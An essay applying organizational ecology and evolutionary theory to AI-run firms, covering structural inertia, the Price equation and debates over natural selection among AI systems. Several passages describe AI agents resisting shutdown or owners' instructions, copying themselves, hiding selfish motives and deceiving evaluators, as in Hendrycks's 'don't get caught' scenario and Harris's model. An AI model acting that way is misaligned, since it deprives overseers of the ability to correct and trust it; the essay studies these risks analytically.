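# Organizational ecology and whether competition would favor self-perpetuating AI-run organizations

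## AI-run organizations and the selection argument

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that explains which organizations exist by studying how often new ones start, how often they fail, and what the survivors have in common. Since the late 1970s, sociologists have applied it to restaurants, newspapers, labor unions and many other human-run organizations. The same reasoning extends to firms in which software makes most of the decisions. Competition might fill an economy with organizations that grow and preserve themselves, even if no owner, designer or AI system intended it. Whether that would happen depends on whether a few premises about variation, survival and copying hold, and most of the evidence for or against them comes from human-run firms.

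### Who makes the decisions

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the strategic and daily decisions, whoever legally owns it. Strategic decisions include which market to enter and how much to borrow; daily ones include prices, orders and replies to customers. Ownership does not settle the matter, since a person can hold every share of a firm that she never directs. A rough scale runs as follows:

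- In an AI-assisted firm, people decide, and AI systems draft, forecast or recommend.
- In a firm with delegated operations, AI systems set prices, reorder stock or place trades within limits that managers fix. The managers keep strategy for themselves.
- In a supervised AI-run firm, AI systems choose the strategy as well, and people can veto it or step in when something goes wrong.
- In a firm with no human in daily decisions, people appear only as owners or legal signatories, if at all.

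The definition covers only supervised AI-run firms and firms in which no human takes part in daily decisions. The scale is a working convention, and real firms will fall between its levels. For example, a manager who approves every proposal within seconds is only formally supervising.

Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, described the far end of this scale in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025). He imagined organizations that AI runs "largely or entirely" while their human initiators stay out of sight. He cited Amazon's supply-chain systems, Waymo's driverless cars and the forecasting agents of trading firms such as XTX Markets as early versions, but these are all delegated operations inside companies that people direct, so they don't meet the definition. Records from the first small businesses run by AI agents now exist as well. Benedict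 speculated that an AI system with enough resources might one day found an organization without any human involvement, which would change how such organizations multiply. He also thought that some might revise themselves beyond the bounds their founders set, in which case their traits might not stay stable for long.

### Counting organizations

In "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organizations. Research in the preceding years had concentrated on how to design and manage efficient ones, according to *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David 2008). On that older view, managers assess their surroundings and change the organization to suit. Ecologists call this adaptation, meaning that a population changes because existing organizations alter themselves. Hannan and Freeman accepted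 that adaptation happens but doubted that it accounts for most of the variety, because sunk investments, internal politics and legal barriers make organizations hard to change. They called this tendency structural inertia. Their alternative was selection, in which a population changes because some kinds of organization fail, grow or are copied more than others. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden 1990) gives a strong statement of the classical position, that foundings and dissolutions produce most of the change in a population because organizations change little once they exist.

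In organizational ecology, a population is all the organizations of one form that draw on the same resources in a given place and period. For example, the table-service restaurants in a town are a population that draws on the town's diners, cooks and premises. A form is the set of core features that define a kind of organization: its mission, authority structure, technology and market strategy. A takeaway counter that answers to a chain's head office and sells to people in a hurry probably belongs to another form, though it also sells dinner.

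Suppose the town has 50 table-service restaurants on 1 January. This number is the population's density. Over the year, 8 new restaurants open and 5 of the original 50 close, so density ends the year at 53. The founding rate, the number of new organizations per unit of time, is 8 a year. The mortality rate, or hazard, is the chance per unit of time that an existing organization ceases to exist, here roughly 5 in 50, or 10% a year. Ecologists call these two rates the population's vital rates.

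Researchers measure the mortality rate per organization but the founding rate for the population as a whole, because organizations often have no obvious parents, according to Hannan's encyclopedia entry *Organizations, Demography of*. Death is also harder to define for organizations than in biology. An organization can dissolve, merge or sell itself to another, and *Organizational Ecology*, Carroll's 1984 review of the field's early work, also counts radical transformation as a way of disappearing. Radical transformation matters for AI because a family firm that hands its decisions to software changes its authority structure, which is a core feature. One could record this as an old firm adapting, or as an exit from the population of human-run firms and an entry into the population of AI-run ones.

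Suppose that after twenty years most of the town's restaurants have a delivery window. The old restaurants may have added windows, or the ones without windows may have closed and been replaced by newcomers that had them. The town would look the same either way, and only a record of when each restaurant opened, changed and closed could show which happened. Ecologists therefore try to collect complete life histories of every organization in a population, including the small and forgotten ones, and Hannan stresses that leaving those out biases the result. A student of American car-making who looked only at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler would miss most of the 180 companies that, by a count Carroll cites, made cars in the United States between 1903 and 1924. The student couldn't learn what made those three firms last without knowing whether the firms that vanished had the same traits.

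The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that selection of this kind applies only to small and unimportant organizations, since large ones rarely die. Carroll answered with Hannan and Freeman's comparison of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, in 1955 and 1975. Only 53.6% of the firms listed in 1955 were still there in the same form in 1975. This weakens Perrow's claim but doesn't quite refute it, because a firm can leave the list by shrinking or merging and still employ thousands of people.

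Hannan and Freeman noted in 1977 that whether a change counts as selection or adaptation also depends on the unit of analysis. If an AI-run firm tries twenty sales agents and keeps the three that sell the most, selection has occurred among the agents and the firm has adapted. The argument below concerns selection among firms.

### The argument in steps

1. AI-run organizations vary. They may differ in how much cash they hold, how much profit they reinvest, how quickly they close a losing line of business and what they do when an owner tries to wind them up. Ecology offers little help on where such differences come from: Carroll observes that most of Freeman and Hannan's work takes variation as given. With AI-run firms the supply of variety is a real question, since many of them could run on the same few models and the same template. The first AI-run businesses give some direct evidence here.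 Studies of legitimacy, imitation and law bear on it from the other side, by showing what pushes organizations to resemble one another.

2. Some variants last longer, grow larger or attract more copies than others, and they do so because of their traits. If the differences came from luck alone, nothing systematic would follow. Nor does a trait help everywhere, since survival depends on the combination of an organization's form and its surroundings, as Carroll points out. Historical counts of foundings and failures, firm records on size and growth, and the experience of high-frequency trading firms all bear on this premise. So do organizations that persist for years while performing badly, because they show that what lasts need not be what performs.

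3. The traits carry over. They have to persist as an organization ages, and they have to reappear in the organizations that copy it. Carroll treats persistence as the main problem for formal organizations, which can in theory live forever and so must avoid losing a useful trait through small changes. Software cuts both ways here. A founder can duplicate an AI-run firm's instructions exactly, which nobody can do with a human management team, but a supplier can also replace the underlying model overnight and alter the firm's conduct without anyone in the firm having chosen it. The theories of structural inertia and of natural selection among organizations deal with this premise.

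4. Those traits therefore become more common in the population, whatever anyone intended. How much more common is a quantitative matter, on which mathematical models, simulated populations of software agents and the histories of industries that changed form have something to offer.

The argument follows an old scheme of variation, selection and retention. Carroll describes how the sociologist Howard Aldrich took the scheme from the psychologist Donald Campbell and applied it to organizations. Freeman complained that it looks like a sequence when all three processes run at once. The numbered steps above could be misread the same way, but they are premises and a conclusion, not stages. In an actual market, new variants would appear while older ones were still failing. Carroll also stresses that evolution in modern ecology means change over time, not progress, so a trait that spreads among AI-run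 firms could be useless or harmful to everybody outside them.

Selection can make a trait more common without making it dominant. Suppose founders start 100 AI-run firms every year, and 10 of them hold large cash reserves, which cut a firm's yearly mortality from 20% to 10%. Each group settles at the size where closures equal foundings, which is the number of yearly foundings divided by the mortality rate. That gives 90 / 0.20 = 450 firms without reserves and 10 / 0.10 = 100 firms with them. Selection has raised the share of firms with reserves from 10% of entrants to about 18% of the population, and it stays there as long as founders keep starting the same mix of firms.

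The outcome changes if new firms are copies of existing ones. If every existing firm has a 20% chance each year of producing another like itself, the number of firms without reserves stays constant, while the number with reserves grows by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years, until customers or capital run short. Mortality rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the people or programs that found new firms copy the surviving ones.

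### Lasting, growing and being copied

An organization's "success" can mean survival, growth, or reproduction, which is giving rise to similar organizations. Organizations often achieve some of these without the others.

American labor unions show that an organization can survive without growing. *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987) mentions a union of skilled printers of currency and stock certificates that was founded in 1899 and still active in 1985. It never had more than 300 members because it had organized every worker in its trade. Across the whole population, the number of national unions levelled off about 40 years before total membership began its steep rise, so counting unions gives a quite different picture of the century from counting members. Similarly, AI-run firms could take half a market as one large firm or as five hundred small ones. Both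 would count as a spread of the form, but a regulator would be unlikely to treat them alike.

An organizational form can also thrive while its members die quickly. Carroll reports that in 1983 California had about 1,600 private institutions of postsecondary education, and that roughly one opened and one failed every day. Closures therefore amounted to nearly a quarter of the stock each year, yet the population hardly shrank. Carroll thought existing studies were weak because they inferred what selection favors from mortality alone. His example was a study of restaurants in which Freeman and Hannan found it hard to imagine entrepreneurs so perverse as to found the shorter-lived kind at unusually high rates. The California schools make such high founding rates more plausible. If AI makes firms very cheap to start, the most common AI-run firm might be one that fails within months and that somebody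 soon restarts.

The same trait could help a firm achieve one kind of success and hinder another, although the examples here are reasoning rather than findings. A firm that keeps two years' expenses in the bank will probably outlast its rivals in a slump but grow more slowly in a boom, because the money sits idle. Heavy borrowing has the opposite effects. A firm that guards its methods protects its own position but leaves imitators little to copy. If it instead publishes its whole set-up as a free template, many similar firms may form and take its customers. A claim that competition favors self-perpetuating AI-run organizations therefore needs to specify whether they would survive longer, grow faster or be copied more often. Evidence that large firms fail less often, for instance, doesn't show whether other firms copy them.

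### Selected for lasting, or wanting to last

A self-perpetuating organization is one whose conduct tends to make it last longer or grow, whether or not anyone in it intends this. Suppose an AI-run firm renews its server contracts automatically, keeps a large reserve and never pays a dividend because its founder downloaded a template with those settings. Suppose also that no agent in the firm has any preference about its future. If firms with these settings outlast others, and founders keep choosing the templates of surviving firms, the settings will still spread.

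An agent's desire to keep operating is distinct from its firm's ability to survive, and may not help the firm. The agent could bankrupt the firm by spending its money on backup copies of itself, or resist an owner's instructions so openly that a court closes the company. An ecologist with perfect records could show that firms with cash reserves survive twice as long as others without learning what any agent inside them wanted. Similarly, a laboratory test in which a model resists being switched off does not by itself show which firms would survive in a market.

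If agents that try to preserve themselves also happen to keep their organizations alive, selection among organizations would make such agents more common. This further claim needs evidence about both the agents and the firms' survival. The distinction between an agent's wish to survive and a firm's persistence also matters for remedies. Testing every agent for that wish and removing those that have it would not change the firm with the downloaded template, because a contract and a dividend rule keep that firm going.

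## Theory of structural inertia

A renewal clause or a dividend rule keeps a firm going only as long as nobody rewrites it. In "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984), Hannan and Freeman explained why organizations might keep their features and why this might help them survive. They had treated inertia as a reason to expect selection in their 1977 article, but in 1984 they argued that inertia results from selection, because organizations that change slowly become common as the others fail more often.

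### From reliability to inertia

Hannan and Freeman thought that customers, investors and employees want organizations to be reliable and accountable, and that formal organizations are better at both than looser groups. Reliability means delivering a product on time and at the promised quality, and accountability means being able to document how resources were used and which rules led to a decision. People may value reliability above efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, illustrated this with the shuttle service of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat. On 12 June 1961 the airline put on an extra aircraft for one person who did not fit on the scheduled flight, and the publicity more than repaid the loss. Accountability matters most where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to show that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedures,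 and this may count for more than whether the patient recovered fully.

To be reliable, an organization has to reproduce its roles, reporting lines and routines every day, even though people fall ill, quit and forget things. Formal goals and standard routines make this possible, but they also give members a stake in the existing arrangements. A dispatcher who has run the same schedule for ten years will probably resist a reorganization that abolishes her post. So the features that make a structure easy to reproduce also make it hard to change, and an environment that favors reliable and accountable organizations also favors inert ones.

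Suppose 100 firms start in the same year. Half reorganize constantly and have a yearly mortality of 20%, while the other half never reorganize and have a yearly mortality of 10%. After five years, about 16 of the first group and 30 of the second remain. Nearly two thirds of the survivors are firms that never reorganize, although no firm has become more rigid. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, formally derived a result of this kind, that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. The restriction matters because a steady stream of flexible newcomers could keep a population flexible however quickly they failed.

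Hannan and Freeman called an organization inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A firm that revises its strategy once a year could therefore be inert in online advertising but not in cement. They also expected organizations to become more inert as they age and grow, because their routines become fixed, so a population can become more rigid even without selection. A researcher who finds that old organizations rarely change still has to determine whether they became rigid over time or their more flexible contemporaries died.

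### Core and peripheral features

The argument applies mainly to the core features that define an organization's form, such as its authority structure or market strategy. Peripheral features shield the core from uncertainty or widen the organization's connections to its environment. Kelly and Amburgey's examples include joint ventures, shared board members and mergers between firms in the same line of business. On this view, an airline changes its core if it buys a hotel chain, but not if it absorbs a similar airline.

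Hannan and Freeman expected core changes to raise mortality because they disrupt the reliability that kept customers and investors loyal. Staff have to learn new roles, and old routines may stop working before new ones start. In this respect a reorganized firm resembles a new one, and new firms generally fail more often than old ones. The disruption lasts longer in complex organizations, because a change in one unit forces changes in the units linked to it. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) later derived that the mortality hazard rises with both the significance of a change and the time an organization spends reorganizing. A change can still be worthwhile if the organization survives long enough to benefit from it.

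Some evidence suggests that core and peripheral features behave differently. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of voluntary social service organizations in which all kinds of change at first seemed to become more frequent with age. Once the researchers allowed for the time since an organization's last change, core changes, such as a new sponsor, became rarer with age, while peripheral changes, such as a new chief executive, became more frequent. Results from other populations were mixed. Older health maintenance organizations took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status, which is consistent with inertia theory, but semiconductor companies moved further from their initial strategies as they aged.

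The theory depends on the boundary between core and periphery, but researchers have not drawn it consistently. The study that Singh and Lumsden describe classed an organization's internal structure as peripheral, whereas according to Kelly and Amburgey, an earlier study of voluntary organizations classed it as core. A researcher could therefore dismiss any harmless change as peripheral after seeing the results.

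### Newspapers and airlines

*Resetting the Clock* (1993), by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett, tested the claim about mortality on 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. A change immediately raised the risk of failure, which then declined over time. It also immediately raised the chance of another change of the same type, and this effect faded too. How much a change affected the risk of failure depended on its type and on when in the newspaper's life it came.

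Suppose, for illustration, that a newspaper's yearly hazard is normally 5%, but a change of format raises it to 10% in the first year, 8% in the second and 6% in the third. Its chance of surviving those three years falls from about 86% to 78%. If the new format then keeps the hazard at 4% permanently, it takes more than nine further years for the newspaper's overall chance of survival to match what it would have been without the change. The change therefore lowers the newspaper's chance of surviving five years but raises its chance of surviving twenty.

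Kelly and Amburgey had found no such danger among American airlines. Of the 136 carriers they followed from 1962 to 1985, 62 failed. They recorded when an airline broadened or narrowed its mix of passengers, mail, parcels and freight, and when it acquired or sold subsidiaries. None of these four changes in market strategy had a statistically significant effect on failure, with two of the estimates positive and two negative. Kelly and Amburgey suggested that organizations with experience of change may develop routines for handling it. Airlines that had made one kind of change were indeed much more likely to make the same kind again.

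Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. The airline study added up each carrier's changes over time, so a diversification in 1965 counted as much in 1985 as one made the month before. Such a measure would mostly miss a danger that fades with time. Changes were also rare. The sample contained only ten cases of airlines selling subsidiaries to narrow their business, and the estimated effect of those changes (0.72, with a standard error of 0.56) is compatible with both no effect and a large increase in failure. Regulation is another difference. Until October 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry, exit and prices, which may have protected airlines from the consequences of a disruptive change.

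Two earlier tests that Kelly and Amburgey summarize had mixed results. Among voluntary organizations, changes of service area and sponsor were associated with higher failure rates, but changes of goals and structure were not. Among California savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change raised failure rates and five had no significant effect. Across these two studies and the airline study, five of sixteen kinds of core change raised mortality and none significantly lowered it. Counting significant results understates real effects when samples are small. Still, the tests support a weaker version of Hannan and Freeman's claim, that some core changes are dangerous, at least for a while.

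Even for this weaker claim, cause and effect are hard to separate. A newspaper may change its format because it is losing readers, and then close for the same reason. The weakest newspapers would close first, so the risk of closure would be highest soon after the change. The fading effect in *Resetting the Clock* therefore fits this explanation as well as it fits disruption. Historical archives seldom contain the internal records that could distinguish the two explanations, a general difficulty that Singh and Lumsden point out.

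### Inertia in AI-run firms

All of these tests concern human-run organizations, so applying the theory to AI-run firms is inference. A new human-run firm may spend months working out who does what, whereas an AI-run firm that starts from a copied configuration has its routines on the first day, and its agents don't quit. Stored instructions and logs could make such a firm unusually reliable and accountable. If reliability brings inertia, as Hannan and Freeman argued, the firm would be inert from the start. Its traits would last, and the population would change mainly through selection.

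The inference that routines produce resistance to change is doubtful for AI-run firms. In human-run firms, much of the resistance comes from people who would lose status or income, but an AI agent that handles refunds has no salary to lose when someone rewrites its instructions. An AI-run firm could therefore be highly reliable and still easy to change, a combination that is unlikely under the 1984 argument. Resistance might then come mostly from outside, for example from lenders who approved a particular business plan or customers who built their own software around the firm's.

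Rewriting an AI-run firm's instructions might take an afternoon. If mortality rises with the time spent reorganizing, as Hannan and colleagues derived, quick rewriting should make core changes safer as well as more frequent. Adaptation would then account for more of the change in the population and selection for less, because a rule about cash reserves that lasts three weeks can have little effect on a firm's survival. Selection could still act on whatever stays fixed, such as the procedure for deciding when to change the instructions.

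Rewriting an AI-run firm can be risky even when it is easy. Customers and lenders still need time to learn what the firm now does. The people or programs making the change may also fail to foresee its effects elsewhere in the firm. For example, an instruction to pursue larger orders could alter how a sales agent treats customers who pay late. Hannan and colleagues derived that selection favors inertia more strongly where structures are intricate and opaque, and firms built from many interacting language-model agents probably have such structures.

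To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need a dated log of each firm's instruction changes and a record of which firms closed. They would have to sort the changes into core and peripheral before looking at the closures. A new tone for customer emails would be peripheral, and a move from selling groceries to lending money would be core. If the risk of closure rose in the weeks after core changes but not after peripheral ones, the theory would apply to AI-run firms. If it rose after neither, the ease of rewriting instructions would have removed most of the danger.

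Researchers could use the same logs to measure how much adaptation contributes to a change in the population. Suppose the number of firms with large cash reserves rises from 40 to 55 in a population of 100. If 5 of the additional 15 are existing firms that rewrote their reserve rule, and the other 10 are new firms that replaced closed firms without large reserves, adaptation accounts for a third of the change.

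Under the theory, an owner who takes strategic decisions back from the software makes a core change, just as an owner who hands them over does. If this change raises mortality, corrected firms would disappear faster than uncorrected ones. The survivors would then include a larger share of firms that are hard to correct or whose owners never tried, even if no AI agent resisted correction. This would not hold where the correction removes a fault that would otherwise have ruined the firm.

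A model upgrade fits the theory poorly. Hannan and Freeman wrote about organizations that change one at a time and largely through their own attempts. If a supplier replaces the model behind 800 of 1,000 AI-run firms overnight, the core technology of all 800 changes at once, however much each would resist a change from within. This isn't selection, because no firm has failed, and it is adaptation only in a loose sense, because no firm changed itself. Airline deregulation also reached every carrier on one day, 24 October 1978, but it changed the airlines' environment rather than their core features. Kelly and Amburgey found that the airlines then became less likely to acquire or sell subsidiaries, although the two researchers had expected more strategic change on the basis of inertia theory.

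It is unclear whether a shared upgrade would kill firms. It could make each firm less predictable, which raises mortality according to the 1984 argument. But customers usually leave an unreliable firm for a steadier one, and if four fifths of the firms in a market became unreliable at once, customers would have fewer steady ones to choose from. A shared change may therefore be less dangerous to a firm than the same change made alone. The 200 firms on other models would be likely to gain, as would human-run competitors.

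If upgraded firms failed more often, selection would favor firms that can refuse upgrades, for instance by running their own copy of an openly released model. These firms would also keep their traits for longer, which would strengthen the case that traits carry over. If upgraded firms did better, refusing would put a firm at a disadvantage, and the population would change with each of the supplier's releases. The supplier's decisions would then explain more about these firms than selection or adaptation among them.

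Model upgrades would allow a cleaner test of inertia than the Finnish newspapers did. When a supplier upgrades the model a firm runs on, the change is not a response to the firm's own troubles, so the effects of change would be largely separate from those of earlier decline. The test would work best if the supplier upgraded its customers in batches on dates it chose, since firms that choose to stay on an old model may differ in other ways. Researchers could then compare closures among upgraded and waiting firms over the same weeks. If upgraded firms closed at a higher rate at first and the difference faded over the following months, the result would match the Finnish pattern, and prior decline would not be the obvious explanation.

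## Theory of natural selection applied to organizations

Stable traits allow selection among existing firms, but natural selection in the biologist's sense also requires firms to have offspring. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, starts from the requirements that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970. Members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). None of these requirements involves genes, so they could apply to firms or computer programs. They also don't specify where new variants come from, or who or what decides which of them reproduce.

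The heredity condition requires offspring organizations to resemble their parents in traits that affect survival. If people who leave a bakery with blue walls tend to paint their own bakeries blue, the color is inherited, but it probably has no effect on how long a bakery lasts. A habit of paying suppliers early would count if the new bakery inherited it and it helped the bakery stay open.

### The Price equation

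In 1972 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection on a trait from every other change between one generation and the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form equivalent to this:

z̄(next) − z̄(now) = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ sₙ (z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here zₙ is the value of a trait in firms of type n, such as their cash reserves in months of expenses, and z̄ is its average over the population. Fitness, f, is the number of offspring a firm leaves in the next period, and f̄ is its average. The first term is positive if firms with larger reserves leave more offspring than others do. The second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, where z′ₙ is the average reserve among the offspring of type n and sₙ is the share of all offspring that come from type n.

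A firm that survives the year can count as its own offspring. Suppose half of the firms in a population hold reserves that cover 12 months of expenses and the other half hold 2 months, for an average of 7 months. Over a year, the firms with large reserves leave an average of 1.1 firms each, and those with small reserves leave 0.9. Selection alone would raise the average reserve to 7.5 months. If owners also cut every reserve by a month, the second term is −1 and the average falls to 6.5 months, even though selection favored large reserves.

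When the trait is fitness and offspring never differ from their parents, the second term is zero and the first is the variance of fitness divided by its mean. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay level. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem. Harris points out that the guarantee no longer holds once offspring differ appreciably from their parents.

For firms, the equation's two terms roughly match the ecologists' distinction between selection and adaptation. If a supplier replaced the model behind 800 firms overnight, the resulting change in those firms would belong in the second term, even though the firms didn't cause it. The equation doesn't identify causes, however. For example, firms with large reserves may have left more offspring because they happened to be in a prosperous city. The equation also requires every later firm to descend from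 an earlier one, so firms without parents need an extra term.

### Parents and offspring among human firms

That is a serious assumption, because organizations often have no obvious parents, as Hannan observed. The closest thing to a birth is probably a spin-off, in which employees leave to start a firm in the same line of business. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, for example, left the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1968 and founded Intel. Founders like these bring routines, contacts and a view of what customers want. But people also leave because they reject their employer's methods, and their firm may then differ from its parent in those same methods. A firm can also have several parents if its founders come from different companies.

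A researcher could test Lewontin's heredity condition on spin-offs by checking whether long-lived firms have long-lived spin-offs, and whether firms that produce many spin-offs have spin-offs that also produce many. A positive result would not by itself establish heredity, because parent and spin-off are often in the same city, and a rich region can keep both in business without any trait passing between them.

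Franchises copy more faithfully, since a manual and a contract specify each outlet's menu, suppliers and look. But new outlets come from the franchisor, not from existing outlets. If a branch in Leeds does well, the franchisor may sell another license, but the new branch will follow the central manual without the Leeds manager's changes. Biologists make a similar distinction between germ cells, which pass genes to the next generation, and the rest of the body, which doesn't. Selection among the outlets of one chain therefore has little lasting effect unless the franchisor revises the manual to match the successful ones.

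Most founders probably copy other firms. A founder may take her prices from one competitor and her delivery system from another. She can copy what customers see much more easily than a credit policy or a dividend rule. Existing firms imitate too, which spreads a trait without any firm opening or closing. Boudry and Friederich call this horizontal transmission and say it tangles the lines of descent. A practice can outlive every firm that first used it, or spread from a famous firm that went bankrupt. When a trait spreads by imitation, its spread is therefore poor evidence that it helped firms survive.

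### Durable and prolific firms

In the earlier example of cash reserves, durable firms made up an even larger share once founders copied existing firms. But copying can also reduce the share of durable firms if other firms multiply fast enough. Suppose 1% of type A firms and 6% of type B firms fail each year, so A firms last 100 years on average and B firms about 17. If founders ignore existing firms and start 60 of each type every year, the number of A firms settles at 60 / 0.01 = 6,000 and the number of B firms at 60 / 0.06 = 1,000, so about 86% of firms are type A.

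Suppose instead that each type founds only its own kind, A at 2% a year and B at 10%. After failures, A grows by 1% a year and B by 4%, a difference of 3 points. If B starts with 1% of the population, the ratio of B to A rises from 1:99 to 1:1 in ln(99) / 0.03, or about 153 years, assuming continuous growth. Heredity therefore lets the prolific type overtake the durable type, which would win without it, even though B firms fail six times as often in both cases.

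A market is unlikely to stay the same for 150 years, but AI-run firms might go through generations much faster. If all four rates were 50 times as high, B firms would last about four months on average and would make up half the population after about three years.

Whether the prolific type, B, wins also depends on how crowding changes the founding and failure rates. Suppose a shortage of customers reduces both types' founding rates by the same proportion. When B has filled the market, its founding rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, just enough to replace its failures. A's founding rate has fallen from 2% to 1.2%, which is still above its failure rate of 1%, so A slowly takes over. Under this kind of crowding, the type whose firms found more new firms over their lifetimes wins. At the uncrowded rates, the average is 2 for A and about 1.7 for B. If crowding instead adds the same amount to both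 failure rates, B keeps its advantage.

### Generalized Darwinism and its critics

In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), the economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen argued for what they call generalized Darwinism, the view that variation, selection and inheritance apply to any population whose varied members compete for scarce resources and pass on solutions to their problems. In business, on their account, people copy habits and routines, while the firm is the unit that competes in the market and survives or fails. A new firm therefore doesn't need a parent firm, because its routines can come from several earlier firms. They didn't claim that routines behave like genes, and they accepted that each domain needs a more specific theory in addition to the general principles.

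Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz had taken the opposite side on a narrower question in *Why Organizational Ecology Is Not a Darwinian Research Program* (2009). They argued that organizational ecology lacks an evolutionary mechanism that could be the main cause of organizational diversity. In Darwin's theory, new forms build up because later variants arise among the descendants of earlier successful ones. But the organizations that ecologists group into a population need not share any ancestry. Differences in mortality within such a population can explain why some forms became rare, but not how any of them arose.

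The two positions are more compatible than they look. In the first version of the two-type example, type A comes to dominate although no firm descends from another, which fits Reydon and Scholz's criticism. Hodgson and Knudsen's theory could still be true of the routines inside those firms. To find out, researchers would have to trace where founders got their routines, which a register of opening and closing dates doesn't show. This matters for self-perpetuating firms because differences in mortality alone could make durable firms common, but only heredity would let each generation of firms build on the last and become better at lasting.

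In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. In Boudry and Friederich's summary, the degree depends on factors such as how faithfully members copy, whether some members specialize in reproduction, whether small changes in design have small effects on success, and how much success depends on a member's own features. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but imperfect and variation is plentiful. Boudry and Friederich count empires and human societies as marginal because they grow at different rates without clear events of reproduction. Most human-run firms are probably close to these marginal cases, with spin-offs somewhat closer to the clear ones.

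### Copying and learning in AI-run firms

An exact copy of an AI-run firm's files would include its credit policy, which an imitator couldn't see from outside. If the files carry a version history, researchers could also determine which firm the copy came from.

Natural selection requires variation, however, which perfect copying doesn't produce. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases because these viruses multiply without mutating. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models reproduced with heritable variation inside a closed environment that supplied the training and computing. Selection made the models better at copying themselves. Most mutations occurred in program code and were lethal, and a lineage that copied itself perfectly stopped evolving. An AI-run firm whose rules are partly in plain English might tolerate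 small changes better, since a reworded instruction rarely crashes a program.

Identical firms also face identical risks. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages whose members each choose one of two actions and leave offspring only if the environment favors that action. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each is favored. For example, if only grocery delivery is profitable in 70% of years and only catering is profitable in the other 30%, then 70% of the firms in a lineage of copies should deliver groceries. If all of them did, the lineage would have about an even chance of surviving two years.

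If copying is inexact, a configuration with lower peak fitness can beat one with a higher peak. Harris illustrates this with a standard biological model, in which a type's long-run success depends on its peak fitness and on how well slightly altered copies do. Suppose two configurations can each vary in two traits. The first has a peak fitness of 4, but the range over which it works well is only as wide as a typical copying change. The second has a peak of 2, but its range is ten times as wide as a typical change. In Harris's formula, the first population multiplies by about 1.5 per generation and the second by about 1.8. A template for a firm that tolerates copying errors could therefore outlast one that performs better when copied exactly.

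Harris considers random mutation the wrong model for AI systems that design their own successors. In his alternative, programs propose descendants and humans decide how much computing power each receives. Fitness doesn't necessarily rise, because a program can design a worse successor, which can then design an even worse one. Fitness does converge on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. A firm that copies its configuration exactly might meet that last condition. But the model excludes communication between AI systems, so it can't represent firms that borrow from competitors.

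AI-run firms could also pass on what they learn. If a firm's agents discover which customers pay late, a copy of the firm can start with that knowledge, whereas a human manager's experience mostly stays with the manager. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares the retraining of current AI systems to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Rainey points out that these systems can accumulate improvements without reproducing. An AI-run firm that updated itself for decades could likewise change greatly and leave no descendants.

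Lo and Zhao compared how quickly populations adapt after the environment changes. If inherited behavior is fixed, the population adapts only as members that already behave well spread, which can take arbitrarily long when they are rare. Inherited learning removes this delay. Where learning is effective enough, adaptation is fastest among agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Such learning appears in the second term of the Price equation.

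Fast learners can also learn the wrong thing. When Lo and Zhao gave agents a mistaken measure of success, agents that generated more variants reached the wrong behavior sooner, while their measured performance improved. An AI-run firm that tests twenty sales policies a week and keeps whichever brings in the most revenue might learn to sell on credit to people who never pay. Bankruptcies would eventually remove such firms, but Lo and Zhao found that correction by natural selection may be slow.

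### The dispute over AI and natural selection

The recent dispute about these ideas concerns AI systems more than firms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, he expected the most influential AI agents to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. In a scenario he labels speculative, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second instruction leaves agents more options, so companies that give it tend to do better. Companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones, and managers stop checking systems that haven't needed correction for months. The evolving population in this scenario is the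 AI systems, and firms are part of the environment that selects them.

Boudry and Friederich answered that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions without producing selfishness. Dog breeding satisfies them too, and breeders have often produced meek and obedient dogs. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but Boudry and Friederich think it determines which traits to expect. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Current AI systems are domesticated on this definition, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

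They considered the objection that a selfish AI system could hide its motives from the people selecting it. They answered that the objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. This is a fair reply to a claim about where selfishness comes from, but it is less reassuring if selfishness arises another way, such as through training, and then survives selection because it is hidden. Harris's model supports part of this worry. If deceiving human evaluators increases a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability would produce, selection favors both ability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment.

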